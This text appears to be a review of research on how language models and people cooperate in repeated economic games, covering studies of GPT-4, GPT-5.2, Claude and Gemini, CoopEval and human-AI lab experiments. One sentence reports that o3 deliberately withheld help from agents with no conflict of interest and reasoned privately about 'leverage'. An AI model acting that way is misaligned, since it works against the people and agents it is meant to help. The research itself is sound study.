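GPT-4 earned 90 points by continuing to defect, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving its partner at once. The partner earned 10 points instead of 82. GPT-4 gained from this only because the partner was scripted to keep cooperating. A person would probably have started defecting too, leaving both players with 5 points a round.

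Akata and colleagues renamed the options, changed their order, added cover stories and replaced points with dollars or coins. GPT-4 and the scripted partner still cooperated in at most 10% of rounds in nearly every version. When the researchers told GPT-4 what the script would do, it defected from the start, so it had not misunderstood the partner. But it returned to cooperating when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

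The Battle of the Sexes tests whether players take turns. If both players choose football, the first gets 10 and the second 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Alternating between the two gives each player 8.5 on average and is the Nash bargaining solution. With a scripted partner that alternated, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. It earned 50 points and its partner 35, whereas alternating would have earned each of them 85. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, GPT-4's unforgiving play increased its own payoff against the scripted partner in that game.

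GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When asked, it correctly predicted the partner's next move from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only watching the game. But it didn't use this knowledge when it chose its own move.

### Asking the model to predict first

Akata and colleagues therefore changed the prompt so that GPT-4 first predicted the partner's move and then chose its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 took turns with the alternating partner from round 5 onwards.

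The researchers then tested the prompt with 195 people, who each played ten rounds of both games. Assignment was random, so about half would have played against ordinary GPT-4 and the rest against the version that predicted first. The researchers told participants that their partner might be a person or a program, but it was always GPT-4.

| Measure | Effect of predicting first | *p* |
|---|---|---|
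| Battle of the Sexes: both choose the same option | More often | < 0.001 |
| Battle of the Sexes: participants' score | Higher | < 0.001 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | Slightly more often | 0.01 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: participants' score | No clear difference | 0.64 |

Participants were also more likely to think that the version that predicted first was human. The experiment shows that changing the prompt alone can make a model a better partner for people, at least in a game that rewards taking turns. It did not pair people with each other, so it does not show whether either version of GPT-4 cooperated as well as a person would have. More mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma should have raised participants' scores, so either the gain was too small to detect or they lost points in other rounds.

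### Differences between later models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompts followed the design by Akata and colleagues and stated the number of rounds, usually ten. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves to 71.5%:

| Model | All cooperation games | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
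|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models reciprocate, while the two small GPT-5 models defect almost regardless of what the partner does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after the partner defects (22.2%) than after the partner cooperates (14.3%).

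Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because they almost never cooperated right after a defection, but tit for tat never does so either. The rules differ once the partner returns to cooperation, when tit for tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after most of its partners' cooperative moves. That looks more like tit for tat, although some of those partners had never defected, and grim trigger would have cooperated with them too.

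Overall cooperation rates also depend on the partners. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other and fixed strategies such as tit for tat, five times per combination. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only the fixed strategies, once each. A model that cooperates after 92.8% of cooperative moves and 4.5% of defections will cooperate about 71.5% of the time if its partners cooperate in 76% of rounds, but only about 40% of the time if they cooperate in 40% of rounds. The lower figure is roughly the rate of Anthropic's small Haiku models, so the 30-point gap between them and the company's larger models may partly reflect their different partners. The study's reported trial counts also do not add up to its stated total, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

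Comparisons among the smaller models are more reliable because these models had the same partners. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% in the GPT-4o generation to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 and 6.3% in GPT-5, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. Newer models have not become steadily more or less cooperative, and an update can turn a partner that reciprocates into one that defects.

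The models diverged further in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had stayed above 54% through round 9, fell to zero. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, according to the research Affonso cites.

### CoopEval and its four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues asked which changes to a game lead models to cooperate. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and a small Qwen model. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

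The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player receives that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Both would do well if they named 5, but each has a reason to undercut the other until they reach 2.

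When they played each game only once, all the recent models defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same players meet again, with a continuation probability of 0.8.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but each player sees the new partner's record. One version also includes the records of that partner's earlier partners.
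- Mediation: a third party moves for every player who delegates to it, following a plan announced in advance. It can cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
- Contracts: the players agree on payments that depend on their moves.

A contract can remove the dilemma. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the partner gets nothing. If the contract requires a lone defector to pay the other player 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

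The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. This table gives average payoffs over the four games, where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more:

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
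| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation and contracts did best, but they require an institution that can carry out a plan or enforce a payment. Two players without such an institution can rely only on repetition, and its results varied widely. On the same scale, repetition scored 0.89 in the trust game and 0.77 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 0.36 in the Traveler's Dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. In the last two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

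The models do best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so good results there are weak evidence of a general ability to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or common in the models' training text. S++ doesn't rely on text about a game to play it.

The models were also insensitive to the continuation probability. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they averaged 1.86 points at a probability of 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9. All three probabilities are above 0.5, the threshold for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in equilibrium. In the experiments that Kasberger and colleagues compared, by contrast, people generally cooperated more as the probability rose.

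### Do models cooperate more or less than people?

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reported that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate more than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models played 100 rounds against partners with different rates of defection. The result appears to conflict with *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), which found that models built for reasoning cooperated less than other models in public goods games.

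Repetition explains part of the difference, since some of the low cooperation rates for reasoning models come from games played only once. In CoopEval, the same models that defected in a single Prisoner's Dilemma achieved most of the possible gain when they played it repeatedly. But repetition does not explain all of the difference. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* also included a repeated public goods game, in which groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less. Affonso cites a figure of about 37% for how often people cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, so recent models are less cooperative than people in those games, though this may not be true of repeated games.

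#### Reasoning

Reasoning made little difference in tests where the same model played with and without it. In CoopEval's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.772 points with reasoning and 1.771 without, and the differences in the other three games were also small. Affonso found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% to 40% of the time in both cases.

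*The Memory Curse* (2026) found much larger effects in older open models. Asking Gemma-3-12B to reason step by step cut its cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma from 100% to 35.3%, and Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in a trust game fell by 93.1 percentage points. These were the largest drops for each model across the games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the more capable models often cooperated every time, with or without reasoning.

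Some reasoning models also bargain unnecessarily. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had no conflict of interest and could help each other without losing anything, yet OpenAI's o3 deliberately withheld help and wrote about "leverage" in its private reasoning. It seems to have negotiated out of habit in a task that called for sharing.

#### Wording and model generation

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT models played the same game differently depending on the cover story, and often cooperated most when the story was about friends sharing. In the study by Akata and colleagues, telling GPT-4 that the other player might make mistakes also changed how it played. Wording can therefore change a single model's results considerably.

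However, an instruction to maximise points does not by itself explain the low cooperation in CoopEval's one-shot games. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, gave five small, older models the same goal over 100 rounds, while telling them that they were human decision-makers. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round. Gemma cooperated in 93% of rounds with a fixed partner and 88% when the prompt said that partners would change. In an earlier experiment, people's cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with changing ones. Gao and Raffo ran few games, but the comparison shows that a high cooperation rate can mislead, because these models seemed to adjust far less than people did to a change of partners.

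The strongest evidence on model generations comes from *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested older and newer models in the same 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 56.8% of rounds and Claude 4.6, a reasoning model, in 56.7%. GPT-4o cooperated in 42.9% and GPT-5.2 in 54.4%. The newer models were no less cooperative overall, though they differed from the older ones in much more than reasoning.

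The newer models did work out the best move more reliably. De Melo and colleagues also used a game in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The newer models always cooperated in this game, while the older ones cooperated in only about 60% of rounds, sometimes because they were copying a partner who defected.

#### The partner

The partner's behaviour had the largest effect on how often the models cooperated. De Melo and colleagues used two scripted strategies, a generous one that rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection, and an extortionate one like the rival in the Bayesian Reciprocator's tournament. The newer models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with the generous partner and 17.7% with the extortionate one. The partner's reputation, which the researchers announced before the game, had a smaller effect, with cooperation rates of 61.9% for a good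 reputation and 41.5% for a bad one.

Average cooperation rates are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different partners. A model that reciprocates can cooperate more than people in one experiment and less in another with the same strategy. Information about the partner can affect cooperation even in a single round. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight of nine models defected almost every time in an ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but many of them cooperated when told that the partner was sufficiently similar to themselves.

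A partner's reputation also affected whether models cooperated in the last round. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in that round, while GPT-5.2 always defected. GPT-5.2 was also the model used in a later laboratory experiment with people. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if the partner had a good reputation, although Gemini 3 Pro had never cooperated in the final rounds of Affonso's study.

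The scripted partners in this study never changed their strategy. A person, however, could defect one round earlier after learning that GPT-5.2 defects at the end, or take advantage of Claude 4.6 in the last round without risk, knowing that it keeps cooperating.

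## Experiments with people and language models

Unlike a scripted partner, a person may learn from one supergame to the next and may be persuaded to make a deal. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at a laboratory in Lancaster. Three groups played with GPT-5.2, and people in a fourth group played with each other.

### A game that favours cooperation

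Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. A lone defector earned 37 and the partner nothing. After each round, the supergame had a 0.80 probability of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. Everyone played seven supergames. GPT-5.2 began each one with no record of the earlier ones, much as a new human partner would. Participants knew when their partner was a language model. Their points in one randomly chosen supergame determined their pay.

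With these payoffs, the earlier condition for grim trigger to sustain cooperation becomes

30/(1 − *p*) ≥ 37 + 17*p*/(1 − *p*).

This gives *p* ≥ 0.35, and the actual value of 0.80 is far above that threshold.

A player also has to think it likely enough that the partner will cooperate. Suppose the partner uses either grim trigger or constant defection. Against grim trigger, a player earns an average of 150 points per supergame by also using grim trigger and 105 by always defecting. Against constant defection, a player averages 68 points with grim trigger and 85 by always defecting. Compared with always defecting, grim trigger gains 45 points if the partner uses it too and loses 17 if the partner always defects, so it is the better choice when the probability that the partner uses grim trigger is more than 17/62, or about 27%.

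The groups differed in whether and when the players could chat. One group played GPT-5.2 without any chat. Another had a single three-minute chat before the first round of each supergame, and a third had a two-minute chat before every round. The people who played each other also chatted before every round. All of them wrote in their own words, whereas S# and its partners had chosen from set phrases. The table gives the percentage of participants' moves that were cooperative:

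| Partner and chat | All rounds | First round | Later rounds | Last three supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 48.9 | 57.7 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.2, one chat beforehand | 84.1 | 91.5 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 84.7 | 88.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Another person, chat every round | 76.3 | 82.8 | 74.3 | 80.0 |

### One conversation is enough

A single chat raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points (*p* < 0.001). Chatting again before every later round added only 0.6 points (*p* = 0.890). Anwar and Georgalos took their payoffs and continuation probability from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in which further chats did increase cooperation between people. Pairs cooperated in 79% of rounds after one chat and 90% when they chatted every round.

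Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to repair cooperation after a defection. GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of essentially every supergame and rarely defected first, so cooperation needed repair less often.

The difference may also come from the rules of the two games. In Dvorak and Fehrler's version, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, and the payoffs depended on the reversed move. A player whose cooperation had turned into a defection could explain this in the next chat. The Lancaster games had no such reversals. Anwar and Georgalos did not include pairs of people who chatted only once, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

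### Cooperation with the AI and with people

When both groups chatted every round, participants cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person (*p* = 0.051, just short of the usual threshold for significance). The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 17 points more cooperation with the AI. In the last three supergames the gap was 3.0 points (*p* = 0.562), and the data are compatible with anything from about 7 points less cooperation with the AI to 13 points more. Anwar and Georgalos therefore found no sign of a machine penalty once people could chat, but they did not establish that people prefer to cooperate with a machine.

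The share of rounds in which both players cooperated differed more, by 14.2 points. That gap depends partly on GPT-5.2's own moves, which also affect how often participants cooperate, because a partner who rarely defects first gives a reciprocating player few reasons to defect. The comparison changes both who the partner is and how the partner plays. Separating the two would require some participants to play GPT-5.2 while believing it was a person.

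The experiment with GPT-5.2 had no human comparison group without chat, and earlier studies give conflicting comparisons. The 49% cooperation rate with GPT-5.2 looks high next to Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs, who cooperated in 26% of rounds without chat. But random reversals made cooperation riskier in their game, where a player needed to be at least 40% confident that the partner would cooperate, compared with 27% in the game with GPT-5.2. In a condition from Kasberger and colleagues that also required 27% confidence, pairs of people cooperated in 60% of moves, which makes 49% look low.

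### How to estimate strategies from choices

Two groups can cooperate equally often while following different strategies. Someone who reciprocates and someone who always cooperates will look alike until their partner defects. Anwar and Georgalos estimated how common each strategy was with the standard strategy frequency estimation method.

The researchers first list candidate strategies. Anwar and Georgalos used six: unconditional cooperation, constant defection, tit for tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, and a trigger strategy that punishes for two rounds. The method assumes that each participant follows one of these throughout, but makes the opposite move by mistake with probability *ε*. If a participant's moves match a strategy in *m* rounds and depart from it in *d* rounds, the probability of those moves under that strategy is

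(1 − *ε*)ᵐ × *ε*ᵈ.

Suppose that *ε* is 0.1 and a participant cooperates in all five rounds of a supergame, although the partner defects in round 3:

| Strategy | Moves it prescribes | Departures | Probability of the actual moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | C C C C C | 0 | 0.590 |
| Tit for tat | C C C D C | 1 | 0.066 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C C C D C | 1 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D | 2 | 0.007 |
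| Two-round punishment | C C C D D | 2 | 0.007 |
| Constant defection | D D D D D | 5 | 0.00001 |

The method does not assign each person to the best-fitting strategy. Instead, it looks for the population shares and error rate that make everyone's moves most probable together, by maximising

Σ over participants of ln(Σ over strategies of share × probability of the participant's moves).

If unconditional cooperation and tit for tat were the only candidates, each with a share of one half, the participant in the example would be 90% likely to be an unconditional cooperator, since 0.590/(0.590 + 0.066) = 0.90.

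If the partner had also cooperated in round 3, every strategy in the table except constant defection would prescribe five cooperative moves, and each would give the same probability of 0.590. This supergame would rule out constant defection but would not show whether the participant would have retaliated.

### Reciprocity with people, unconditional cooperation with the AI

Among participants who chatted every round, the most common estimated strategy was tit for tat when the partner was a person, at about 40%, and unconditional cooperation when the partner was GPT-5.2. Among those who chatted with GPT-5.2 only once, it was grim trigger, at 56%.

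These estimates rest on few informative rounds, because cooperation was high in every group with chat. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that this limits how well they can separate unconditional from conditional cooperation. The problem is worse with GPT-5.2 than with human partners, who made more unprovoked defections. Since GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, most of its defections must have been responses to a participant who had already defected. The GPT-5.2 data therefore show mainly how people reacted to being punished for their own defections, and much less about how a loyal participant would react to an unprovoked one, which is what most clearly separates tit for tat from unconditional cooperation.

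The estimates for participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 every round also depend heavily on which supergames are included. In Anwar and Georgalos's first published figures, the share of unconditional cooperation was 40% over all seven supergames but 12% over the last three. In those last three, the method spread participants almost evenly over five strategies, and no share differed significantly from zero. People may have become more guarded with experience, but their overall cooperation hardly changed, so the method may have had too little information to tell the strategies apart.

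GPT-5.2's strategy is easier to identify than the participants' because, unlike them, it often faced a partner who defected first. After one chat, tit for tat and grim trigger together made up about 90% of its estimated play. With chat every round, the first version's estimates were 66% for tit for tat, 23% for unconditional cooperation, and 12% for win-stay lose-shift.

### Why the first version reached different conclusions

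The first version of the study, from March 2026, had only the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2, with 126 participants in total. Anwar and Georgalos used Dvorak and Fehrler's data for the human side of the comparison. The October 2026 version added the group without chat and the group of human pairs, with 108 more participants.

The conclusions about strategies almost reversed:

| | First version | October version |
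|---|---|---|
| Human comparison group | Participants in an earlier study | New participants in the same laboratory |
| People with people, chat every round | Mostly unconditional cooperation (71% in the last three supergames) | Tit for tat commonest |
| People with GPT-5.2, chat every round | No dominant strategy in the last three supergames | Unconditional cooperation commonest |
| Interpretation | People approach an AI defensively | People reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with an AI |

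Participants' choices against GPT-5.2 were the same in both versions. The versions differed mostly because of the new comparison group. Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs cooperated in 99% of rounds in the last three supergames when they chatted every time, so the 82% with GPT-5.2 looked like a failure to build trust, but pairs of people in Lancaster reached only 80%.

The random reversals in Dvorak and Fehrler's game can't explain why their pairs cooperated more, since such reversals make cooperation harder. The two groups of participants may have differed, or some detail of the procedure may have mattered. The gap of nearly 20 points between the two sets of human pairs is much larger than the gap between human and AI partners in the October version. Researchers who compare human players from one study with AI players from another can easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the AI.

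The change in strategy labels also depended on the choice of rounds, because the first version's main figures came from the last three supergames. Even in that version, unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy with GPT-5.2 across all seven supergames when people chatted every round.

The October version also does not support the first version's claim that people sent fewer emotional and social messages to an AI than to other people. In the October version, 19% of what people wrote to GPT-5.2 before a round had such content, compared with 9% of what people wrote to each other, although this difference was not significant.

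### Promises and threats

GPT-5.2 wrote much more about strategy than its partners did. The following table covers everything that one player wrote before one decision, and gives the percentage of these texts with each kind of content:

| | GPT-5.2, one chat | Its partners, one chat | GPT-5.2, every round | Its partners, every round | People with people, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise or commitment | 97.5 | 39.0 | 99.2 | 27.1 | 45.2 |
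| Threat to punish | 95.5 | 10.9 | 64.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning about payoffs | 77.8 | 32.4 | 68.3 | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| An explicit rule for later rounds | 98.2 | 20.9 | 80.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Anwar and Georgalos sorted the messages with a program that matches phrases. On texts they had not used to develop it, the program agreed with the human coding of stated strategies in 87% of cases, while two human coders agreed with each other in 77%.

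Pairs of people in this experiment never threatened each other and rarely stated a rule, yet tit for tat was their most common estimated strategy. People can evidently reciprocate without announcing it. People playing with GPT-5.2 stated more plans when they had only one chat, because that chat had to cover the whole supergame. GPT-5.2's long, strategic messages may also have prompted them to reply with similar ones.

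Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats only about half the time. Their evidence mostly describes GPT-5.2's behavior. When a player had promised to cooperate if the partner did, and the condition held, the player cooperated in 94% of cases after one chat and 98% with chat every round. But people made only 23 of the 441 conditional promises in the one-chat group and about 10 of the 520 in the group that chatted every round.

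The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in the group with chat every round where a player made a threat just after the partner had defected. The player then defected in half of these cases. GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats in this group, and people made about 14. Even if all 14 were among the 108 cases, people would account for only 13% of those cases.

The measure may also count some threats as broken when they were not. After a defection, a player can offer a fresh start and threaten to punish the next defection. If the player then cooperates in that round, the measure would count this as a failure to carry out a threat, even though cooperating broke no threat.

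There is less evidence about people playing each other. In these pairs, a cooperative move followed 85% of the texts that contained a commitment and 78% of those that didn't. People in these pairs stated an explicit rule 28 times and followed it 27 times. People who played GPT-5.2 with chat every round followed 22 of 26. Most of these rules called for cooperating with a partner who was already cooperating, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether people punish when they have said they will.

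### Experiments with other models

In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 participants each play the 0-1-3-5 Prisoner's Dilemma three times with GPT-4 Turbo, for 50 rounds each time and without chat. The researchers introduced the model once as a person, once as a program with hand-written rules and once as a language model. An experimenter sat in view behind glass to make the supposed human partner believable.

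| Supposed partner | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| A person | 54.0% |
| A language model | 47.7% |
| A rule-based program | 47.5% |

Participants cooperated significantly more with the supposed person than with the supposed language model (*p* = 0.029) or the supposed rule-based program (*p* = 0.026). They also took about 14% longer to decide with the supposed person than with the supposed language model. Because the actual partner was always the same model, this design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's strategy, which the Lancaster comparison could not do. But the model reacted to each participant's moves, so a small initial difference could have grown over 50 rounds.

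The sample was small, and the effect differed between men and women. The 15 men cooperated in 58.4% of rounds with the supposed person and 42.4% with the supposed rule-based program. The women cooperated most with the supposed rule-based program. Jiang and colleagues say the order of the three games was random, but elsewhere say the game with the supposed person came third. If that game always came last, practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference.

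About half of the moves in this study were cooperative, as in the Lancaster group without chat, even though the payoffs and the model were different. People seem to cooperate with language models at a moderate rate when they play without chat, but two experiments are too few to establish a typical rate.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) examined how people adapt when a partner changes strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Ten people each played against a fixed strategy, a partner that switched strategy once, and a language model. They adapted to the switch more slowly than the best-performing model but cooperated more in the long run, which lowered their immediate payoffs. With only ten people, the study offers at most a hint that people and models adapt differently.

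### More than one kind of game

Nearly all of these experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma, as does *Playing Prisoner's Dilemma Games with a Large Language Model* by Orland, Takemoto and Külpmann (2026), another working paper that Anwar and Georgalos cite. Among the repeated-game experiments, only the study by Akata and colleagues added a second game, the Battle of the Sexes, but it had no chat.

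Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of two-player games in a large online experiment. When ChatGPT took over the partner's decision, people showed less fairness, trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination. They did not react this way when unsure whether they faced a person or a model. These were single decisions, so the experiment does not show whether people and a model could build cooperation over many rounds.

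The Lancaster results may not carry over to games where the cooperative arrangement is harder to find. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players only have to persuade each other that they will keep cooperating. In the Alternator Game, they would also have to agree to take turns and decide who goes first, and in Endless they would have to agree on what is fair. Free conversation could help more in such games than set phrases do, because the model could answer an objection with a different offer. But it could also fail in more ways, since GPT-4 took turns in the Battle of the Sexes only when the prompt made it predict its partner's move first.

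*Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2024) presents a free toolkit for such experiments. It connects language models to oTree, the platform Anwar and Georgalos used for their games.

### Can a program exploit unconditional cooperation?

Unconditional cooperation did participants little harm in Lancaster, because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. A program that set out to maximise its own payoff would be another matter. The table gives the average points per supergame with the Lancaster payoffs:

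| What the program does | The person's strategy | Program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Either strategy below | 150 | 150 |
| Always defects | Tit for tat | 105 | 68 |
| Always defects | Unconditional cooperation | 185 | 0 |

The program loses by defecting against a person who plays tit for tat, but if the person always cooperates, defecting gains the program 35 points and the person loses everything. If people do stop reciprocating when their partner is an AI, they remove the program's incentive to cooperate.

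Probably few participants would have kept cooperating with such a program. The method classifies people as unconditional cooperators based on how they played with a partner that gave them little reason to retaliate. In a direct test, GPT-5.2 would defect without provocation in some supergames, both after promising to cooperate and without a promise, and researchers would compare people's responses with how they treat a human partner who does the same.

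That test would be useful in practice because GPT-5.2 does not cooperate in every setting. In the 20-round games of de Melo and colleagues, it always defected in the last round with a generous partner. In Lancaster, nobody knew which round would be the last. Someone who learned to trust the model there could lose by trusting it in a game with a known last round.

People can also exploit the model. Without chat, they often defected against GPT-5.2 even though it had started by cooperating. A model that never retaliates may also fail to get people to cooperate. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), 1,152 people took part in an experiment using one-shot games with communication. They cooperated as much with models that acted fairly as with human partners, but less with purely cooperative models.

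Like generous tit for tat, GPT-5.2 can protect itself without punishing every defection. In the Lancaster game, a person gains 7 points by defecting once but loses an average of 24 if punished in the next round, so punishing 30% of defections is enough to make defecting unprofitable. If GPT-5.2 punished only half of them, as the figure for its threats suggests, a person who defected once would still end up 5 points worse off on average.

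## What changes when people know the partner is a machine

Participants in the Lancaster experiment knew that GPT-5.2 was a language model, and when they could chat, they cooperated with it no less than with a person. Many earlier experiments had found a machine penalty, meaning that people cooperate less when they know or believe their partner is a machine.

To measure this penalty, researchers have to separate it from the effect of how the machine plays. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues did this in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines* (2025) by having people play only with other people and telling some of them that their partners were machines.

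Nearly 2,000 participants played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each round, they chose how many tokens to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Players got back only 0.4 of each token they contributed, so each did best by keeping everything, although all four gained if all contributed. Groups whose members believed that the other three were machines contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens on average (95% confidence interval).

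The initial prejudice explains only part of this gap. Everyone in these groups held the same false belief, so each player also saw a smaller pool and had a reason to give less in the next round.

### Expectations, guilt and the machine's payoff

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to cooperate less, feel less guilty about exploiting it, or care less about its payoff. These causes are hard to separate in a repeated game, where a player may also defect to retaliate. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used games that people played only once and asked participants what they expected their partner to do. The AI imitated the choices of earlier human players, and the researchers told participants that its developers wanted it to reason similarly to humans.

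In their Trust Game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the other games, both players moved at the same time. The table gives percentages for a human partner first and an AI second:

| Game and role | Participants who cooperated | Participants who expected the partner to cooperate |
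|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, first player | 74 / 78 | 56 / 55 |
| Trust Game, second player | 75 / 34 | 79 / 83 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49 / 36 | 59 / 52 |
| Chicken | 69 / 56 | 67 / 70 |
| Stag Hunt | 86 / 80 | 78 / 79 |

Participants' expectations of cooperation did not differ significantly between human and AI partners. Their own cooperation was significantly lower with an AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Chicken and as the second player in the Trust Game, all cases where a player can profit by exploiting a cooperative partner. The second player in the Trust Game already knows that the first has cooperated, so low expectations can't explain the drop from 75% with a person to 34% with an AI. Among participants in the Prisoner's Dilemma who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI.

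The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply wanted to beat the machine. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100 but leaves the partner with nothing. Few people defected against the AI, so people who exploited it in other games seem to have done so for their own gain, not to beat it.

The evidence about guilt comes from another game, in which the partner took a risk for the participant and could not gain from it. The participant could then split $2 evenly or keep it all. 43% of participants split the money with a human partner, compared with 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything reported significantly less guilt when the partner was an AI (*p* = 0.0003). However, they reported their feelings after the decision, so Karpus and colleagues could not show that feeling less guilt led them to keep the money.

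People may feel little guilt toward a machine because it has no use for money. To test this, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, varied who received the machine's earnings. They had found that 132 of 160 earlier studies didn't tell participants who received them. In their experiment, 899 people each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of which gave the chooser more. They got no feedback between choices, so they had no reason to build a reputation or retaliate.

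| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| A person | 29.9% |
| A machine; an uninvolved participant gets the money | 24.3% |
| A machine; its programmer gets the money | 23.5% |
| A machine; no information | 14.5% |
| A machine; it keeps the money itself | 13.4% |
| A machine; nobody gets the money | 9.4% |

When a machine's earnings went to a person instead of to nobody, the gap between machine and human partners shrank by about 70%. The remaining difference of about six percentage points must have another cause, since a person then received the money whether the partner was a human or a machine.

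Von Schenk and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much people would pay to help a partner who had less than they did. Participants would give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's payoff by £1, about 31 pence if the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a person, and almost nothing if no person received the machine's earnings. They also rewarded a machine's kind moves only when a person benefited. But they disliked having less than a machine about as much as they disliked having less than a person.

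When participants had no information about the machine's earnings, they answered 41.9% of the time that nobody received the money. A separate group of 150 people, who read the same instructions but did not make the choices, gave that answer only 18.2% of the time. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people form such beliefs in a self-serving way. Experiments that leave out this information may therefore partly measure a convenient guess that the machine's points are worthless.

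### Fifty rounds with S++ under a true or false label

A repeated game gives people time to learn that a machine is a good partner. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that tested whether they do. In it, 698 people recruited online played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either S++ or another person. The researchers told about half of each group truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the rest the opposite.

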